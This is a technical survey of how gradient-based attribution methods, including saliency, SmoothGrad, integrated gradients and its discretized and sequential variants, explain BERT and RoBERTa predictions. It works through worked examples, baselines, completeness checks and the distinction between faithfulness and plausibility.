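# Explaining the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa with attribution and adversarial methods

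## What BERT and RoBERTa compute, and what a token score claims

BERT and RoBERTa are language models that turn a text into numerical vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Developers adapt them to tasks such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Google researchers published BERT in 2018. In 2019, researchers from Facebook AI and the University of Washington published RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer and on more data. Both models process a whole text at once, using more than a hundred million learned parameters that a person cannot interpret individually. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining single predictions, mostly by scoring each input word's importance or by changing words and observing the effect on the output.

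*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) presents an open-source toolkit for explaining language models. In one example, BERT predicts the hidden word, marked [MASK], in "The [MASK] rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". It gives "nurse" a probability of 47.1%, "woman" 16.4%, "doctor" 10.0%, "mother" 3.4% and "girl" 3.0%. The toolkit then shades each word in the sentence by its importance for "nurse", producing a saliency map. According to the caption, the map shows that BERT used "her" and "emergency" to predict "nurse".

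This reading is a claim about what happened inside the model, though it is easy to accept because a person would use the same two words. For it to hold, the numbers behind the shading would have to track BERT's reliance on a word, and "her" would have to make "nurse" more likely, not less. One would also expect the prediction to change if "his" replaced "her", but the paper does not report that test. Whether these conditions hold depends on how BERT computes 47.1% from the sentence and on what exactly the toolkit measured.

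### From a sentence to a prediction

BERT's tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end, with another [SEP] between the two texts when a task involves a pair. The toolkit displays the example as fourteen tokens, including the full stop, with [MASK] as the third.

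Each token then becomes a vector, called its embedding. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) defines the embedding as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair. The word "to" occurs twice in the example, and the two occurrences have the same token vector but different embeddings because their positions differ. Each vector has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two main models, and 1,024 in BERT-large.

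A stack of encoder layers (12 in BERT-base, 24 in BERT-large) processes these vectors. Within a layer, an attention head compares the vector at each position with the vectors at all positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix information from the whole sequence. Twelve heads run in parallel in each BERT-base layer, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. A token in BERT can draw on tokens on both sides, whereas in the GPT model of the time it could draw only on tokens to its left. The "nurse" example depends on this because every clue to the missing word is to the right of [MASK], and a left-to-right model would have only "The" to go on.

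After the first layer, the vector at the position of "her" also contains information from the other positions. By the last layer, this mixing has happened twelve or twenty-four times. Gradient-based methods therefore usually assign their scores to the input embeddings, where each vector still represents a single token.

What happens at the top depends on the task. In masked language modelling, the pretraining task of predicting a hidden token from the words on both sides, an output layer takes the final vector at the [MASK] position and computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. For a word w with logit z(w),

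p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over all entries v. The ratio between two probabilities thus depends only on the gap between their logits: 47.1% for "nurse" against 10.0% for "doctor" means a gap of ln(4.71), or about 1.55. It also follows that a word in the sentence can raise the probability of "nurse" without touching its logit, simply by lowering the logits of its rivals.

A BERT classifier computes its answer from C, the final vector at the [CLS] position, which comes first in the input. To build one, developers fine-tune the pretrained model, training it further on labelled examples of one task. They add a matrix W with one row per class, and the class probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ). For a two-class sentiment task in BERT-base, W adds 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them. The output layer has no direct access to the final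 vectors of the words, so "dreadful" can make a prediction negative only through the attention that carries information to the [CLS] position. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy, so an explanation of one copy may not apply to BERT in general.

Pretraining selects 15% of token positions for prediction. It replaces 80% of these with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. [MASK] does not occur during fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues introduced the random and unchanged tokens to reduce this mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning, but did not eliminate it. An explanation method that replaces a word of a review with [MASK] therefore gives the classifier a kind of input that was absent from its fine-tuning data.

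### Where RoBERTa differs

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott et al., 2019) kept BERT's architecture and changed its training. Many of the changes, such as larger batches, do not directly affect how one explains a prediction, but the new tokenizer does. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 pieces built from bytes, without BERT's rule-based preprocessing, and it can encode any string without an "unknown" token. The two models may therefore split the same word in different places. To compare their scores, one first has to combine the scores of each word's pieces, and the result can depend on whether one adds them, averages them or takes the largest.

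BERT and RoBERTa also use their special tokens differently in pretraining. BERT is trained to predict, from the vector at [CLS], whether the second segment of its input followed the first in the source text. Liu and colleagues found that dropping this task matched or slightly improved results, so they left it out of RoBERTa. RoBERTa therefore learns to classify from the vector at its first position only during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also packed sentences from several documents into one input, with an extra separator token between documents, so a separator in RoBERTa's pretraining could mark a change of subject.

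Finally, RoBERTa was trained on over 160 GB of text, compared with 16 GB for BERT. The larger collection adds news, web pages and stories to BERT's books and Wikipedia. The models learn associations between words, such as the one between "her" and "nurse", from this text, so there is no reason to assume that these associations are equally strong in both models. Findings about BERT therefore need to be tested separately on RoBERTa.

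### The toolkit behind the "nurse" map, and its successors

The map for "nurse" comes from a gradient. Each token's gradient is a vector with one entry for each entry of the token's embedding, giving the rate at which an output changes when that embedding entry moves a little. For the output, Wallace and colleagues used the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They treated the model's own answer as the correct label because they wanted to explain what BERT predicted, whether or not it was correct. They then took the length of each token's gradient vector as its attribution score, a single number for that token's importance to one prediction.

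The score for "her" is a length, so it is never negative and doesn't show whether "her" moved BERT toward "nurse" or away from it. The caption therefore goes beyond what the scores support on this point.

The toolkit has two more saliency methods. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path that starts from a baseline input without information, here a sequence of all-zero embeddings, and SmoothGrad averages them over many slightly noisy copies of the sentence. The toolkit also has two adversarial attacks, which change the input. HotFlip swaps words until the prediction changes, and input reduction deletes as many words as it can without changing the prediction. All five methods share one interface. A short function turns the model's prediction into a labelled example, the model computes its loss on that example, and a hook on the embedding layer records the gradient during the backward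 pass. If a prediction has several parts, the toolkit explains each one separately, as it did for the tags in a sentence where a model had tagged a person, an organisation and a location.

The paper's main contribution was the common interface, since earlier code tended to work for only one model or task. The paper is much less useful as evidence about BERT, because BERT and RoBERTa appear in only one of its six tasks, masked language modelling. Its text classifiers were older designs, such as the BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. Its more striking findings, such as an entailment model that predicted a contradiction based on the word "politics", came from other tasks. Wallace and colleagues also did not test whether their maps reflected what the models had done. Such a test should not be expected of a software demonstration, but without one the "nurse"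 caption is supported only by the map itself.

AllenNLP, the library the toolkit runs on, is no longer maintained. Its developers posted a notice saying that they had stopped adding features and updating dependencies, and that they would help with bugs only until 16 December 2022. The last release, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *allennlp 2.10.1* (2022), came out that October. The developers also say that the Interpret component has no alternative, and they ask for someone to take it over.

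Other packages still offer these methods. According to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the Captum library provides plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and adversarial attacks for models written in PyTorch. It had reached version 0.9.0 by July 2026, though its developers have retired its visual interface. The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) still has a visual interface, which shows saliency maps in a browser and lets the user edit a sentence and compare predictions. Its latest release as of July 2026 was Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024). The SHAP library, which scores features by a method from game theory, is under steady development, and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list new versions in March and May of that year. ferret is the closest match to this subject because it runs gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one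 input) on the same text classifier, then scores the explanations against each other. It is a niche product, though, and pepy.tech's *ferret-xai* page counted 538 downloads in thirty days in mid-2026, including automated ones.

BERT-type models are still common test cases in these packages. LIT loads a small BERT sentiment classifier by default, and ferret's worked example explains a multilingual model related to RoBERTa. These examples do not show how many organisations still run such models.

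### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map can be judged on its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people, or on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take these terms from earlier work and urge researchers to keep the two apart. The "nurse" map is highly plausible, but that has no bearing on whether it is faithful.

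Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's actual reasoning. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model did. Improved human performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Neither is human approval of the highlights, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

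Researchers need indirect tests instead, and Jacovi and Goldberg find that the existing ones rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another. Saliency maps need this "linearity assumption".

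They set these out as the working assumptions of the field and do not necessarily endorse the last. That one looks doubtful for BERT, because attention lets the effect of one word depend on the others. The "nurse" example suggests such dependence. "Woman", "mother" and "girl" also suit "her" but have no particular link to a hospital, so "her" may favour "nurse" only in combination with "emergency" or "patient". A map with one shade per word cannot show this joint effect.

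Some of these maps may still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model by definition, so there will always be inputs on which the two diverge, and calling a method "unfaithful" because of them is easy and uninformative. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This question is more useful, but answering it requires measurements on the model being explained, which a demonstration on one sentence does not provide.

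### Sensitivity, contribution and counterfactual claims

Even a faithful score needs a statement of what it measures. Readers tend to take a high score for "emergency" as one of three claims: that the output reacts strongly to small changes at this token (sensitivity), that the token supplied a certain amount of the output (contribution), or that the model's prediction would have been different without the token (counterfactual).

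These can differ even in a trivial model. An invented example measures how strongly a sentence suggests a hospital as h = min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if "emergency" is present and b is 1 if "patient" is present. When the sentence contains both words, a + b is 2 and h is capped at 1.

| Claim about "emergency" | Calculation in the invented model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | slope of h as a moves slightly around 1 | 0 |
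| Contribution | even share of the rise in h from 0 (neither word) to 1 (both) | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | fall in h when "emergency" goes and "patient" stays | 0 |

A gradient would give "emergency" a score of zero, although h is nonzero only because of the two hospital words. Now suppose the words have graded values, such as a = 0.05 and b = 0.5. The sum stays below the ceiling, so the slope is 1 for both words. A gradient would therefore rank them equally, even though "patient" contributes ten times as much to the output.

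Wallace and colleagues were careful about this distinction when describing the attacks. They write that HotFlip answers a "sensitivity question", and that the version which aims for a chosen prediction answers an "almost counterfactual" one. They describe the saliency maps only in terms of "importance", which readers tend to interpret as contribution. InfoQ's news report *AI Researchers' Open-Source Model Explanation Toolkit AllenNLP Interpret* says that the maps show how much each token "contributes" to the prediction. Captum's introduction describes attribution scores in the same way, with the sign as the direction of the contribution and the size as its strength. But it does so alongside integrated gradients, a method designed to divide up a change in the output, which the lengths of plain gradients do not do.

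For the "nurse" sentence, the map supports the claim that a tiny shift in the embedding of "her" or "emergency" would change the loss for "nurse" more than an equal shift at the fainter words. Such a shift does not turn "her" into another word, because the embeddings of real words lie some distance apart. Finding out whether BERT would still predict "nurse" for a man requires replacing "her" with "his" and running the model again. Even a large drop in the probability of "nurse" would show only the effect of that swap, since using "their" or removing the pronoun would be a different comparison.

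## Choosing the output to explain and scoring tokens by gradient

A gradient measures how fast an output changes, and BERT computes several outputs for every prediction, so scoring tokens by gradient requires choosing an output first. The toolkit behind the "nurse" map uses the loss for the model's own answer, while other software uses the logit or probability of a class. That class may be the predicted or the correct one, and one can also explain the difference between two classes.

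### Which class, and which number

Suppose a classifier labels a negative film review as positive. The gradient for "positive" helps show why the model made the mistake, and the gradient for "negative" shows which words affect the score for the correct label. In the Stanford lecture slides *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts explains the output for the true class, using a RoBERTa model that classifies tweets as negative, neutral or positive.

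In a two-class model, the two probabilities add up to one, so their gradients are exact opposites. Choosing the other class therefore flips the sign of signed scores and leaves gradient norms unchanged. With three classes, a word that lowers the probability of "positive" may raise that of "neutral" rather than "negative", so the maps for two classes can differ in more than sign.

The choice between logit, probability and loss can be worked out in the same way. Let d be the predicted class's logit minus the other class's logit in a two-class model, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Then

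gradient of p = p(1 − p) × gradient of d

gradient of the loss (−log p) = −(1 − p) × gradient of d.

The factors in front are the same for every token, so on a single input, d, p and the loss rank the tokens identically by gradient norm. Signed scores based on the loss have the opposite sign, and a developer has to flip them before reading them as support for the prediction. The factors also shrink toward zero as the model becomes more confident, so raw score sizes are not comparable across reviews. None of this applies to a single class's logit, because a word can raise that logit while raising the other class's logit by more.

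In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) compared the two versions on BERT classifiers that turn a single score into a probability. Switching from the score to the probability made little difference to plain gradients or gradient times input, but it changed the results for integrated gradients. The formulas above account for this, because integrated gradients combines gradients from many points and p(1 − p) varies from one point to the next.

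In masked language modelling, "nurse" competes with every other entry in the vocabulary. The gradient of its log probability is

gradient of log p(nurse) = gradient of z(nurse) − Σ p(v) × gradient of z(v),

where z is a logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss thus compares "nurse" with a weighted average of everything BERT might have predicted. A word may score highly because it favours "nurse" over "woman", because it favours "nurse" over "doctor", or because it rules out verbs, and a single map merges these effects.

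In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) separate them by comparing a target word with a "foil", a word the model might have predicted instead. They take the gradient of the target's output minus the foil's, then reduce it to a score per token in the usual way. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary gradient-times-input map gives most of the weight to "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing". The contrastive maps show that "dog" pushes the model towards "barking" rather than "crying", and that "stop" pushes it towards "barking" rather than "walking". For the "nurse" sentence, "doctor" would be a natural foil for examining the effect of "her", and "woman" for examining the effect of "emergency".

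Yin and Neubig tested the idea on sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself", so a good explanation should highlight it. Overall, contrastive scores agreed with such rules better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. But a model can pick the grammatical word for a reason other than the rule, and an explanation that agrees with the rule would then be misleading. The tests also used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which read only the context to the left, so it is unclear how much the method would help with BERT. It has less to offer for a two-class classifier, because the probability already depends only on the difference between the two logits.

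### Word pieces and special tokens

Gradient methods score tokens, but readers want scores for whole words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) shows a review that calls a film "junk food cinema at its greasiest", with "greasiest" split into several tokens. Integrated gradients ranks "gr" among the most important tokens, while Enguehard's method ranks "ea" among them instead. The two methods may well agree about "greasiest" as a whole.

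When signed scores divide up a change in the output, adding the scores of a word's pieces is the natural choice because it preserves the total. In an invented example, a word's three pieces score 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, and a neighbouring unsplit word scores 0.45. Adding gives the split word 0.4, which ranks it second, while taking the largest score gives it 0.5, which ranks it first. Gradient norms do not divide up a total, and adding them favours words with many pieces. One alternative is to take the largest norm. Another is to join the gradients of all the pieces into one long vector and take its length, which still grows with the number of pieces, but more slowly.

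Special tokens have embeddings and gradients too, and the "nurse" map displays [CLS] and [SEP] along with the words. Hiding them makes a map easier to read, but if the scores are meant to add up to a total, the visible ones no longer do. Integrated gradients can avoid this problem by using a baseline input that keeps the special tokens. Potts's baseline for RoBERTa keeps the opening and closing tokens and replaces every ordinary token with padding. Since a token's score is proportional to its difference from the baseline, these two tokens score zero, and the words' scores account for the whole change in the output.

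Before displaying the scores, Potts subtracts their mean and divides by their norm. This is convenient for colouring text, but subtracting the mean makes the scores add up to zero, so some tokens would appear to lower the output even if every token had raised it. Raw scores are safer if the signs matter.

### Turning a gradient into a score

Write F for the chosen output, x(i) for the embedding of token i, and g(i) for the gradient of F with respect to that embedding. Computing all these gradients takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The two most common ways of reducing each one to a number are

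gradient norm: s(i) = √(Σ g(i,j)²)

gradient times input: s(i) = Σ g(i,j) × x(i,j),

with both sums running over the embedding's entries j. The first formula is the L2 norm. Some software uses the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, and some takes the plain mean of the entries, in which positive and negative ones cancel.

The gradient's norm is the fastest rate at which F can change when the embedding moves a short distance in any direction. Gradient times input measures change only along the direction of the embedding itself. It estimates how much F would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. Two tokens with invented two-dimensional embeddings show how much these measures can differ.

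| | Token A | Token B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | |
| Gradient | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 2.83 | 1.41 | A |
| L1 norm | 4 | 2 | A |
| Mean of entries | 2 | 0 | A |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | B |

Token A has the larger gradient, but it is at right angles to the embedding, so shrinking the embedding slightly would have no effect on the output. Token B has a smaller gradient that lies partly along its embedding. The model and gradients are the same in every row, so only the reduction changes which token scores highest.

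Something similar happens on real text. In a film review shown by Bastings and colleagues, a BERT sentiment classifier's gradient norm is highest for the token "eastwood", while gradient times input gives that token the lowest score and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on planted words, the choice between L1 and L2 made no difference for BERT, but the mean performed badly.

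The reduction also matters for methods that improve on a plain gradient. Wallace and colleagues take the L2 norm for all three of their saliency methods, including integrated gradients. The entries of an integrated-gradients vector are signed shares of a change in the output, so their sum is the token's share. If the entries are 0.5 and −0.3 (invented numbers), the sum is 0.2 but the L2 norm is 0.58. Two programs that compute identical integrated-gradients vectors can therefore rank the tokens differently if one sums the entries and the other takes the norm.

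### SmoothGrad

A gradient describes the slope at a single point, and in a deep network the slope can change sharply over a short distance. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues proposed averaging over the neighbourhood in *SmoothGrad* (2017). The method adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages:

smoothed g(i) = (1/n) Σ g(i) at x + ε(k), with ε(k) drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

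For text, Wallace and colleagues add the noise to every embedding, average the gradient vectors, and then take the length of the average. The formula in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) averages finished maps instead. The order matters if the gradients point in different directions. For example, gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to a vector of length 0, but their lengths average to 1. The 0 means that the token has no consistent effect in the neighbourhood, while the 1 means that the output is sensitive to it at both points.

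The noise level σ is harder to set for text than for images. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the inventors of SmoothGrad got sharper maps with noise of about 10–20% of the range between an image's smallest and largest pixel values. Embeddings have no comparable fixed range. Even for images, *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that the noise pushes some samples outside the valid input range, which adds further noise to the map. With BERT, nearly every noisy embedding corresponds to no token, so the average describes the model's behaviour on inputs it never receives.

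SmoothGrad can be combined with other gradient methods, including integrated gradients. *SmoothGrad* reports that this makes image maps more visually coherent, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging nearby gradients does not help when the whole neighbourhood is flat. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though f(0) is 0 and f(2) is 1. The function is saturated, meaning that the input has already had its full effect and a small change to it no longer affects the output. A classifier's probability saturates in the same way when a review contains more evidence than the model needs.

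Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) partly to deal with this. The method compares the input with a baseline input b and collects gradients along the straight line between them. For token i,

s(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) · ∫ g(i) at [b + α(x − b)] dα, for α from 0 to 1.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

1. Choose a baseline embedding for every token.
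2. For k = 1 to m, move all the tokens to b + (k/m)(x − b) together.
3. Run the model at each of these points and compute the gradient of F for every token.
4. Average the m gradients of each token.
5. Take the dot product of this average with x(i) − b(i).

For f(x) = min(x, 1) with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In the capped "hospital" model h = min(1, a + b), the plain gradient gave "emergency" and "patient" scores of zero. Integrated gradients, with both words absent in the baseline, gives each a score of 0.5.

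### Completeness as a numerical check

The agreement between score and output in these examples holds generally. Completeness means that the scores of all tokens add up to the change in the output:

Σ s(i) = F(x) − F(b).

Gradient norms lack this property, and gradient times input has it only in special cases, such as a linear model with a baseline input of zero.

Completeness provides a simple test of the calculation. Subtracting F(x) − F(b) from the sum of the scores leaves a remainder, delta. With five steps, the sum for min(x, 1) is 0.8, so delta is −0.2. With 101 steps, the sum is about 0.99. A large delta usually means too few steps, but it can also come from a bug, such as explaining the logit while checking against the probability, or leaving on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If F(x) and F(b) are almost equal, delta itself is more useful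 than a percentage, which would require dividing by a number close to zero.

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the inventors of integrated gradients needed between 20 and 300 steps to get within 5%. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) also uses a 5% threshold. Enguehard tested BERT on SST2, a collection of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and found that going from 50 steps to 250 reduced delta from 0.304 to 0.055. But the more accurate scores were hardly better at identifying words whose deletion lowered the model's confidence. Numerical error was therefore probably not the explanation's main weakness beyond a moderate number of steps.

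Passing the check does not show that the scores are faithful, because infinitely many sets of scores have the right total. The case for the integrated gradients scores rests on further axioms, such as implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs receive identical scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argued that such axioms single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacements, each of which makes the method unique within a specified class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that such results fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

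A complete set of scores also cannot show how inputs interact. With inputs (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 for both the product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, even though neither input affects the product without the other, while each affects the average independently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges this limit and does not address interactions between inputs.

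### What counts as an uninformative input

The scores explain a difference from the baseline input, so two baselines can give different sets of scores, each correct for its own comparison. Sarpong and Commey show this with the same product x₁x₂. From (0, 0), the scores are 0.5 and 0.5. From (1, 0), they are 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from that baseline.

A black image is a fairly natural baseline for a vision model, but text has no obvious equivalent. For BERT, the usual candidates are a vector of zeros, the embedding of [PAD] (the filler that brings short texts up to a common length) and the embedding of [MASK]. The zero vector is easy to use but doesn't correspond to any token. If software applies it to the whole embedding sum, it also removes position information. A [PAD] or [MASK] baseline can keep each position vector and change only the token.

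Enguehard argues for using [MASK] as the baseline. Training does not teach the model what [PAD] means, so its embedding could be close to some words and far from others by accident. [MASK] replaces all kinds of words during pretraining, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to all of them. Enguehard writes the [PAD] embedding as a vector of zeros, but Bastings and colleagues found that zero and [PAD] baselines gave different results in BERT, so the two should not be treated as interchangeable.

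His experiments support the choice. Comprehensiveness, one of his measures, is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the 20% of words with the highest scores. On SST2, replacing [PAD] with [MASK] as the baseline for integrated gradients raised comprehensiveness from 0.235 to 0.345 for BERT and from 0.227 to 0.405 for RoBERTa. It also rose for both models on his two other review datasets. His log-odds figures improved too, but they are weaker evidence for comparing the baselines because that measure replaces the top words with a filler token, and the filler seems to have changed along with the baseline. For BERT on SST2, the log-odds for gradient times input changed from −0.454 to −0.263, even though that method uses no baseline input.

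Still, a fine-tuned classifier's output on a row of [MASK] tokens may not be neutral. The model has not seen [MASK] since pretraining, and even then it never had to classify a text made up only of [MASK] tokens. If the logit for "positive" were, say, 3.0 for a review and 2.5 for the row of [MASK] tokens, the scores would add up to only 0.5, leaving most of the logit unexplained. Printing F(b) next to the map makes this visible.

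### Why a zero baseline can add nothing in BERT

Bastings and colleagues found that, in BERT, integrated gradients from a zero baseline located planted words with the same precision as gradient times input, to two decimals, in all nine of their settings. Increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 changed nothing. Layer normalisation may explain this odd result, though the argument that follows is a derivation, not a result of their experiments.

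BERT's code adds up a token's three embeddings and then normalises the sum: it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, before applying a learned scale and shift. Multiplying the vector by a positive number a multiplies the deviations and the standard deviation alike, so a cancels. If x stands for the embedding sums of all the tokens, then for every a above 0

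F(ax) = F(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives a × ∇F(ax) = ∇F(x), where ∇F is the gradient. Hence

∇F(ax) = (1/a) × ∇F(x).

Every point on the line from zero is x multiplied by k/m, so the gradient there is m/k times the gradient at x. Averaging over the m steps gives (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) × ∇F(x). The integrated-gradients score is therefore gradient times input multiplied by a constant, about 5.19 for 100 steps and 7.49 for 1,000. The constant is the same for every token, so both methods rank the tokens in the same order.

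The argument assumes that the path scales the whole embedding sum, because the cancellation fails if the position vector stays fixed while the token's own vector shrinks. It also ignores the small constant that real layer normalisation adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The two methods gave different results in the LSTM that Bastings and colleagues tested, which is consistent with the explanation because an ordinary LSTM has no layer normalisation.

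If the conditions hold, gradient times input would also give every token a score of zero, apart from small effects of the stabilising constant and rounding errors. Layer normalisation treats each token separately, so scaling a single token's vector also leaves F unchanged. The slope of F along that vector, which is what gradient times input measures, must then be zero. To a first approximation, the stabilising constant affects all tokens' scores by a common factor along the path, so the two rankings could still agree, but both would reflect only these small effects.

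A completeness check would reveal the problem, because the computed scores would add up to almost zero while F(x) − F(0) would generally not be close to zero. The output changes only in a tiny region next to zero, and evenly spaced steps miss it. One remedy is to apply integrated gradients after the first normalisation. Potts does this for RoBERTa by using the output of the model's embedding module, which includes that step.

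### Paths built for text

Even with a good baseline input, the straight line to it passes through embeddings that belong to no word. Sanyal and Ren object that a model's gradients at such points may be unreliable, since the model learned from the embeddings of actual tokens. Their method, discretized integrated gradients (DIG), bends the path so that it stays near real words. Starting from a word such as "good", it proceeds as follows:

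1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary and choose one as an anchor.
2. Check every coordinate of the anchor. If it does not lie between the current word and the baseline, replace it with a value a small step from the current word toward the baseline.
3. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, and search again from the anchor.

The score is the sum, over all the points and coordinates, of the gradient multiplied by the distance to the next point. DIG has two versions. GREEDY picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and MAXCOUNT picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.

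Sanyal and Ren compared DIG with four other gradient methods on SST2, IMDB (longer film reviews) and Rotten Tomatoes (single review sentences), using [PAD] as the baseline. They conclude that DIG was better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the exception being RoBERTa on IMDB. For BERT, comprehensiveness on SST2 rose from 0.237 with integrated gradients to 0.292 with the GREEDY version of DIG. For RoBERTa, it fell from 0.222 to 0.218, and the MAXCOUNT version reached only 0.227. Their conclusion also overstates DIG's performance on sufficiency, which measures how much confidence the model loses when given only the top words. Plain gradient times input had better sufficiency than DIG for BERT on all three datasets.

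Closeness to real words may not explain the gains. On SST2, MAXCOUNT kept BERT's path closer to the vocabulary than GREEDY did but scored worse. On IMDB, anchors drawn at random from the entire vocabulary achieved most of the improvement for DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. DIG also complicates the completeness check, because adding more points lengthens the path and increases the error. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between existing points. For DistilBERT on SST2, this reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% but slightly worsened the log-odds result.

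Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) continue this approach in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* with a different way of choosing points near real words. They report better results than existing methods on almost all of the same three metrics in tests on sentiment classification and question answering.

Enguehard objects that integrated gradients moves every token toward the baseline at once, so the points along the way may correspond to a sentence with a different meaning or none at all. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) moves one token at a time and keeps the others fixed. For token i, the baseline is the original sentence with [MASK] at position i. The method computes integrated gradients along the path from that baseline to the original sentence, then sums the attributions over token i's embedding dimensions. It repeats this for every token and divides each score by the norm of the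 vector of scores.

The following table gives comprehensiveness in Enguehard's experiments, where higher is better.

| Model and dataset | IG, [PAD] | IG, [MASK] | DIG, [PAD] | DIG, [MASK] | SIG, [PAD] | SIG, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST2 | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.390 |
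| RoBERTa, SST2 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.291 | 0.404 |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.153 | 0.223 | 0.318 | 0.361 |

DIG beats ordinary integrated gradients (IG) in every row with [PAD] but loses in every row with [MASK]. Changing the baseline input therefore improved IG more than the specially built path did, which weakens the case for staying close to real words. SIG has the highest value in five of the six rows. Enguehard describes it as robust to the choice of token, and its results with the two tokens are close for BERT. For RoBERTa on IMDB, however, its result falls from 0.404 with [MASK] to 0.291 with [PAD].

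SIG is also simpler than its formula suggests. Completeness holds for each token separately, so before the final division a token's score equals

F(x) − F(x with [MASK] in place of token i).

Two runs of the model give this number directly, without gradients or integration. Dividing all the scores by the same length does not change their order, so in exact arithmetic SIG ranks tokens by how much the output falls when [MASK] replaces each one in turn, a procedure called occlusion. This may partly explain SIG's good results, since comprehensiveness also measures how much the output falls when words are removed.

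The equivalence matters because direct replacement would take only one model run per token, plus one for the original text, whereas SIG repeats the whole integration for every word. That repetition makes SIG about 25 times slower than integrated gradients on SST2 with the same number of steps. On IMDB, Enguehard needed around five days on one graphics processor to explain BERT's or RoBERTa's predictions for 2,000 reviews.

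It also means that the scores no longer divide up a single total. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with 0 as the replacement value, each input scores 1 before the final division, so the scores sum to 2 although the output is 1. In the capped "hospital" model, "emergency" and "patient" both score 0, whereas integrated gradients gave them 0.5 each. SIG therefore measures the effect of removing one token while keeping the others, and can miss words that duplicate each other's evidence.

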